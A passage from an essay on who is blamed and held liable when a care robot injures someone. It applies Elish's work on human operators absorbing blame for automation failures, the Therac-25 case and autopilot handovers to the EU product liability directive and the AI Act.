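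Duties of human oversight could make this kind of blame more likely, because a carer with a screen and a stop button is much easier to blame than one without them, even if she had no time to use them. Elish describes a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while its screen indicated that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer, and victims sued the manufacturer. The operators were hard to blame because they had no way of knowing what had happened, apart from patients' reports of pain.

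Elish also notes that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, only the pilot can be found at fault. A robot maker similarly shifts blame to the carer if its safety assessment assumes that the carer will catch every mistake the robot makes, although supervisors often miss rare failures.

The new directive partly counters this. The maker has less to gain from blaming the carer, because that doesn't reduce the compensation it owes the woman. The directive's recitals also count a user's lapse of concentration as foreseeable, so a robot that is safe only when someone watches it constantly may well be defective. But neither rule protects the carer from dismissal or prosecution.

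Oversight duties can also protect the carer if some of them are owed to her. An employer will find it harder to put all the blame on her if it hasn't given her the training and authority that the AI Act will require, but that duty won't cover a lifting robot classed as machinery. Her best defence may then be a log of how long she had to react, which the maker probably has. The directive lets the injured woman, but not the carer, ask a court for that log.

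Elish's article is about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability. But Elish warns that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights. If the person in the kitchen was the woman's daughter, she might feel too guilty to suggest a claim, even though the maker would owe her mother the full €60,000.
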